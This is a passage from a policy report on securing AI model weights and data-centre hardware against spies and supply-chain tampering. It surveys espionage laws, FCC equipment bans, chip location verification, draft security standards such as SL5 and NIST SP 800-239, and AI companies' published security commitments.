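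A second supplier protects against shortages, but it protects against tampering only if a spy must compromise both suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues require links between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If each manufacturer had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 0.25%. If a company instead bought half its servers from each of two makers with the same 5% risk, and put the same model weights on all of them, a spy would need to compromise only one maker. The chance that at least one was compromised would be 9.75%. Using two server makers would therefore make theft more likely than using one, although the company could keep half its servers running after an attack that disabled the rest.

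A company that designs its own accelerator doesn't have to persuade a supplier to add security features or share design files, but developing the chip takes a long time. When OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced their accelerator in October 2025, they had been working together for about 18 months and planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026. The cost isn't justified for an order of 1,000 servers, but it may be for a company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

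Smaller companies can apply the same idea to less complicated parts. The SL5 draft calls for custom development of critical components when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and a company that does this must keep the source code, build instructions and tests so that it can maintain the components. For BMC firmware, a company could start with the free OpenBMC, remove functions it doesn't need and install the modified firmware on all 1,000 servers during quarantine. It would then be responsible for fixing flaws in the firmware itself.

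## What do laws and standards require?

No general American law requires an AI company to vet its researchers, inspect its servers or check the firmware of its accelerators. Existing laws punish thieves, keep some foreign equipment off the market, and set conditions for selling to particular customers or in particular places. The detailed security standards are voluntary.

| Rule | Force | Whom it binds | What it covers |
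|---|---|---|---|
| US Economic Espionage Act | Criminal law | Thieves and those who help them | Trade secrets |
| Taiwan's National Security Act | Criminal law | Thieves and those who help them | Secrets in listed technologies |
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Binding once the Pentagon changes its contract rules | Its AI contractors | Insiders, theft, tampering, suppliers |
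| FCC Covered List | Binding | Makers and importers of new equipment | Listed companies and products |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with a voluntary code | Providers of the most capable models | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| California's SB-53 | Binding | Large AI developers | Published safety and security plans |
| NIST draft, SL3, SL5, S.O.L.I.D. | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Data centres, staff or devices |

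### Punishing theft

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, both of which require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. The law may therefore not protect the secrets of a company that was careless with them.

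| | Economic espionage | Trade secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or a body or agent working for it | Anyone other than the owner |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The thief intended it or knew it would happen |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

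Benefit to a state is hard to prove because it depends on what the thief intended or knew when he took the files. Prosecutors have to connect the theft to a foreign government, its agent or an "instrumentality", meaning a body that the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Showing that the theft would help China's economy, for example, is not enough. A private start-up in Shanghai may have a state-backed investor and a public university as a customer without being an instrumentality, and the documents needed to establish whether it is one are usually abroad.

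A thief may also want a government's money without particularly wanting to help that government. A California judge drew this distinction in 2010, in the case of two engineers accused of stealing chip designs. Linwei Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme could be read the same way, although his espionage convictions failed for a different reason, the dates of the evidence.

Prosecutors can avoid the problem by charging only trade secret theft. They give up five years of the maximum sentence, but that may make little difference in practice. Ding's sentence was less than a tenth of the maximum for a single theft count.

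Under Taiwan's National Security Act, amended in 2022, anyone who steals a trade secret in a "national core key technology" for a foreign state or a body it controls faces 5 to 12 years in prison. A second offence, with a term of 3 to 10 years, requires only that the thief meant to use the secret outside Taiwan. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under this law with stealing details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. Prosecutors did not have to show that Japan's government was involved.

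The second offence would fit a case like Ding's, since he plainly meant to use Google's files in China. But the Taiwanese law protects only technologies on an official list, such as chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, so an AI training method might not qualify. The law is also harsh on an engineer who takes a secret to an ordinary foreign competitor.

### Conditions for the Pentagon's suppliers

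The closest thing to a US security mandate for AI companies applies only to those that work for the Pentagon. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and incident reporting. Its strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

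The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules to require compliance from companies that develop, run, store or host its AI. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro calls the provision "an important first". The advocacy group ARI argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the provision closes a "dangerous gap" in the protection of military AI.

The law's effect will depend on what officials write. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the new contract rules, only for a progress update to its defence committees, due in mid-June 2026. The law defines the technology to be protected as including model weights, source code, training methods and data. The definition doesn't mention accelerators or servers, but it does include "all associated components", and officials will have to decide what that phrase covers. They must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would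 slow AI development. The law doesn't apply to companies without Pentagon contracts.

### Bans on foreign equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, can keep equipment out of data centres without regulating the companies that run them. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and it cannot authorise new products on its Covered List. The list once named particular suppliers but now includes categories of foreign-made products. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) examines this change.

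Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the FCC extended its ban to drones in December 2025, home routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. Of these, inverters matter most to data centres because they turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. The ban covers inverters that work in parallel with the grid and can communicate remotely, except some that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit.

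None of these categories includes accelerators or servers, but the FCC is extending its restrictions from finished products to the parts inside them. It announced this plan in July, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*. By October it had begun to ban devices that contain certain foreign chips, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. On 29 October it also voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*).

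These bans depend on where a product comes from and apply even if no one has found anything wrong with it. An inverter assembled in Texas would normally count as foreign if domestic parts made up only 60% of its cost, because the threshold is 65%. A router built in Ohio could stay on sale with the same dangerous flaw as a Chinese one. Models that the FCC authorised before a ban also remain legal, so the ban doesn't affect equipment already in use. A ban may still reduce future risk, since a foreign government has more power over manufacturers on its own territory.

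The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked the FCC in September to take a "more targeted" approach (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Submits FCC Comments on Expanded Supply Chain Risk List*). China's commerce ministry called the July additions discriminatory and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). The newsletter *Small Agency, Big Reach* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) points out that a sudden break with Chinese suppliers would hurt American data centres, because the United States still relies on China for optical modules.

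### Should exported chips report where they are?

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, aims to catch smugglers by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be or that someone had tampered with its location verification.

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is without satellite navigation by sending the chip a random number to sign and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 400 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip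 seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

Someone who extracts the chip's private key can fool the check by answering from Singapore while the chip is in Shenzhen. The check also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that is where it should be.

Nvidia and other opponents argue that compulsory controls in chips would weaken security and drive customers to foreign suppliers. In 1993 the United States proposed a similar measure, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the government decrypt them with legal authority. A researcher found a way around the government's access the next year, and few people wanted to buy a telephone designed to let the government listen in.

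Supporters reply that a location check doesn't let anyone access a customer's data or turn off a chip. Data-centre accelerators already sign random numbers for attestation, so the check could use an existing function. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that could help customers locate their chips.

The supporters have the better case on the engineering, provided that the mechanism can only sign and reply and that outsiders can inspect its code. The opponents have a stronger case about trust, because the bill would also have officials study further security mechanisms for chips, and a foreign buyer can reasonably worry about what might come next. China's regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, before any such law existed. A harmless feature can still reduce sales if customers can't confirm that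 it is harmless.

China also restricts foreign hardware. Its cybersecurity law lets officials review equipment bought for critical infrastructure, and in May 2023 they barred operators of such infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory maker. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had also told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. This was unpublished guidance rather than a law, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it required or whether officials granted exceptions. The guidance also served China's aim of building its own chip industry, just as American bans help American manufacturers.

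### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act goes further than American federal law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, whoever their customers are. The European Commission can fine providers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories promise to set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. They also commit to measures such as background checks for people with access to unreleased weights, a register of every device that stores those weights, and inspections of sensitive sites for unauthorised devices, though they may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and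 Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB-53 makes large developers publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can therefore reduce its risk of these fines by promising less in its framework.

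The two systems differ most on reporting a theft. Signatories to the EU code agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. Under SB-53, stolen weights count as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, which a spy quietly copying a model would probably not cause.

### Standards that nobody has to follow

Companies that want to do more than the law requires have had little suitable guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for sites that train AI. For example, they rely on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, often too fast to inspect. The think tank recommends adding AI-specific "overlays" to existing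 standards instead of writing new ones.

NIST has begun this work with a draft published on 27 July, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has an overlay. It ranks threats to firmware among the most serious and describes the supply chain for AI hardware as "poorly secured". But it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project, so it offers little help against most of the insider and supply-chain attacks a company has to worry about.

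The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, and private companies don't have to follow it, though that could change. The law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST guides became conditions of federal contracts. One of them is SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft builds on.

| Standard | Status in 2026 | Who has adopted it |
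|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 | First public draft; comments closed on 25 September | Nobody yet; it is not a set of requirements |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Presented at a NIST workshop in July | No publicly known adopter |
| SL5 standard | Version 0.1, March | No publicly known adopter |
| Open Compute S.O.L.I.D. | Version 1.0, January | No publicly known list of compliant products |

RAND has been turning SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders, into a standard. RAND's Jair Aguirre presented it on 22 July, in the same session as the SL5 overlay and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to a NIST workshop programme (2026). SL3 is a more practical target than SL5 for most companies, since some developers already say they aim for it.

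Nobody has adopted the SL5 draft, although influential people contributed to it. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, but warn that the people they list do not necessarily endorse the document. The group's goal for 2028 or 2029 is only to make SL5 possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate much of their research.

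A narrower version may be achievable sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and communication rules that have been mathematically proven secure. Running a finished model takes far fewer people and programs than developing a new one, which makes strict isolation easier. But these buildings wouldn't protect the research that produced the model.

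The most concrete standard for individual devices comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that the group began a programme of independent device audits, S.A.F.E., in 2023 but did not specify what manufacturers should build. S.O.L.I.D. sets those requirements. Firmware must carry signatures that future quantum computers couldn't forge, and devices must block rollbacks to old, vulnerable versions. Servers and accelerators also need a root of trust, and Caliptra is the preferred design for servers.

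The article promotes an audit service from Keysight, a testing company, and names no product that meets S.O.L.I.D. The standard would still save buyers from writing their own requirements, but it would not stop a determined spy with physical access. S.O.L.I.D. calls for encrypted server memory, but the types it gives as examples do not detect when an attacker replaces new data with old.

### What AI companies promise

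By 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the most serious risks of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights as a common element, but the policies differ in which attackers they are meant to stop. Companies revise them often, so this comparison covers the 2025 versions.

| Company | Attackers or level of protection | Insiders |
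|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate espionage teams, but not states that target it specifically | Covers employees, except those with continuing access to systems that process weights |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Follows RAND's levels |
| OpenAI | Stronger controls for more capable models, with no RAND level | Limits access to what each person needs |
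| xAI | A motivated attacker who does not work for a state | No separate level of protection |
| Meta | Protection against theft where feasible and commercially practical | Limits the most dangerous models to a small group of experts |

Anthropic states its exception openly, but the exception is large because it covers the people with continuing access to the model weights, whom a spy would most like to recruit. Google describes the security levels in its policy as recommendations and says their value depends partly on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

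The five companies promised less about hardware in these policies. Anthropic listed hardware procurement among the things it must secure, without saying what its staff would check. None of the five promised to inspect a sample of its accelerators or to refuse servers whose parts can't attest to their firmware. They may do more in private, and they have good reason not to reveal their checks to spies.

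Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The scores are based on what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they cover risk management as a whole, so they don't rank the companies on security. The researchers also object that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let a company keep its promise almost whatever it does. A company that combined the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments are possible.

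### Should governments require security, and pay for it?

The economic argument for mandatory rules is that a theft can harm people outside the company. Suppose a security programme costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of losing a model from 4% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the programme saves the company an average of $20 million a year, so its directors will reject the programme. If the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to national security, the total average saving is $220 million a year, and the public would want the company to go ahead. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that accepts slower research for security may lose to one that doesn't.

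Rules could also give buyers more bargaining power with their suppliers. One AI company may be unable to persuade Nvidia to add a security feature, but Nvidia would have to take the request seriously if the law required every large customer to have that feature.

Opponents reasonably reply that nobody yet knows what to require. The SL5 draft is at version 0.1, NIST has not written its guidance on suppliers and staff, and no one has shown that a leading laboratory can work at full speed under SL5. A premature law could make companies spend money on passing audits while spies use methods that the auditors don't check. Strict rules would also be hardest on small companies and could slow American laboratories without affecting foreign ones.

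RAND has compared four approaches governments could take, ranging from compulsory federal standards to voluntary partnerships. ARI favours the strict end of that range for advanced AI in general, with binding standards, penalties and government-accredited inspectors. Section 1513 relies on the government's power as a customer. This approach is easier to adjust than a law for the whole industry, but it doesn't reach companies that don't want to sell to the government.

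Requiring companies to report thefts and tampering confidentially would be the easiest rule to justify now. It would cost little, wouldn't depend on a finished standard, and would give the government evidence about which attacks happen. Companies fear leaks and embarrassment, but signatories to the EU code are already expected to make similar reports.

Public money is harder to justify for leading AI companies, which can afford their own locks, guards and secure rooms. It is easier to justify for things that no company can supply alone or that all would share, such as government vetting, tests by teams with an intelligence service's skills, and faster ways to inspect chips. A company that paid to develop a better X-ray scanner, for example, would also help its rivals.

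The time it takes to develop an accelerator limits what any of these policies can achieve by 2028 or 2029. A law passed in 2027 could change contracts and reporting within months, but a chip designed after the law took effect would probably not reach data centres until 2029 or later.
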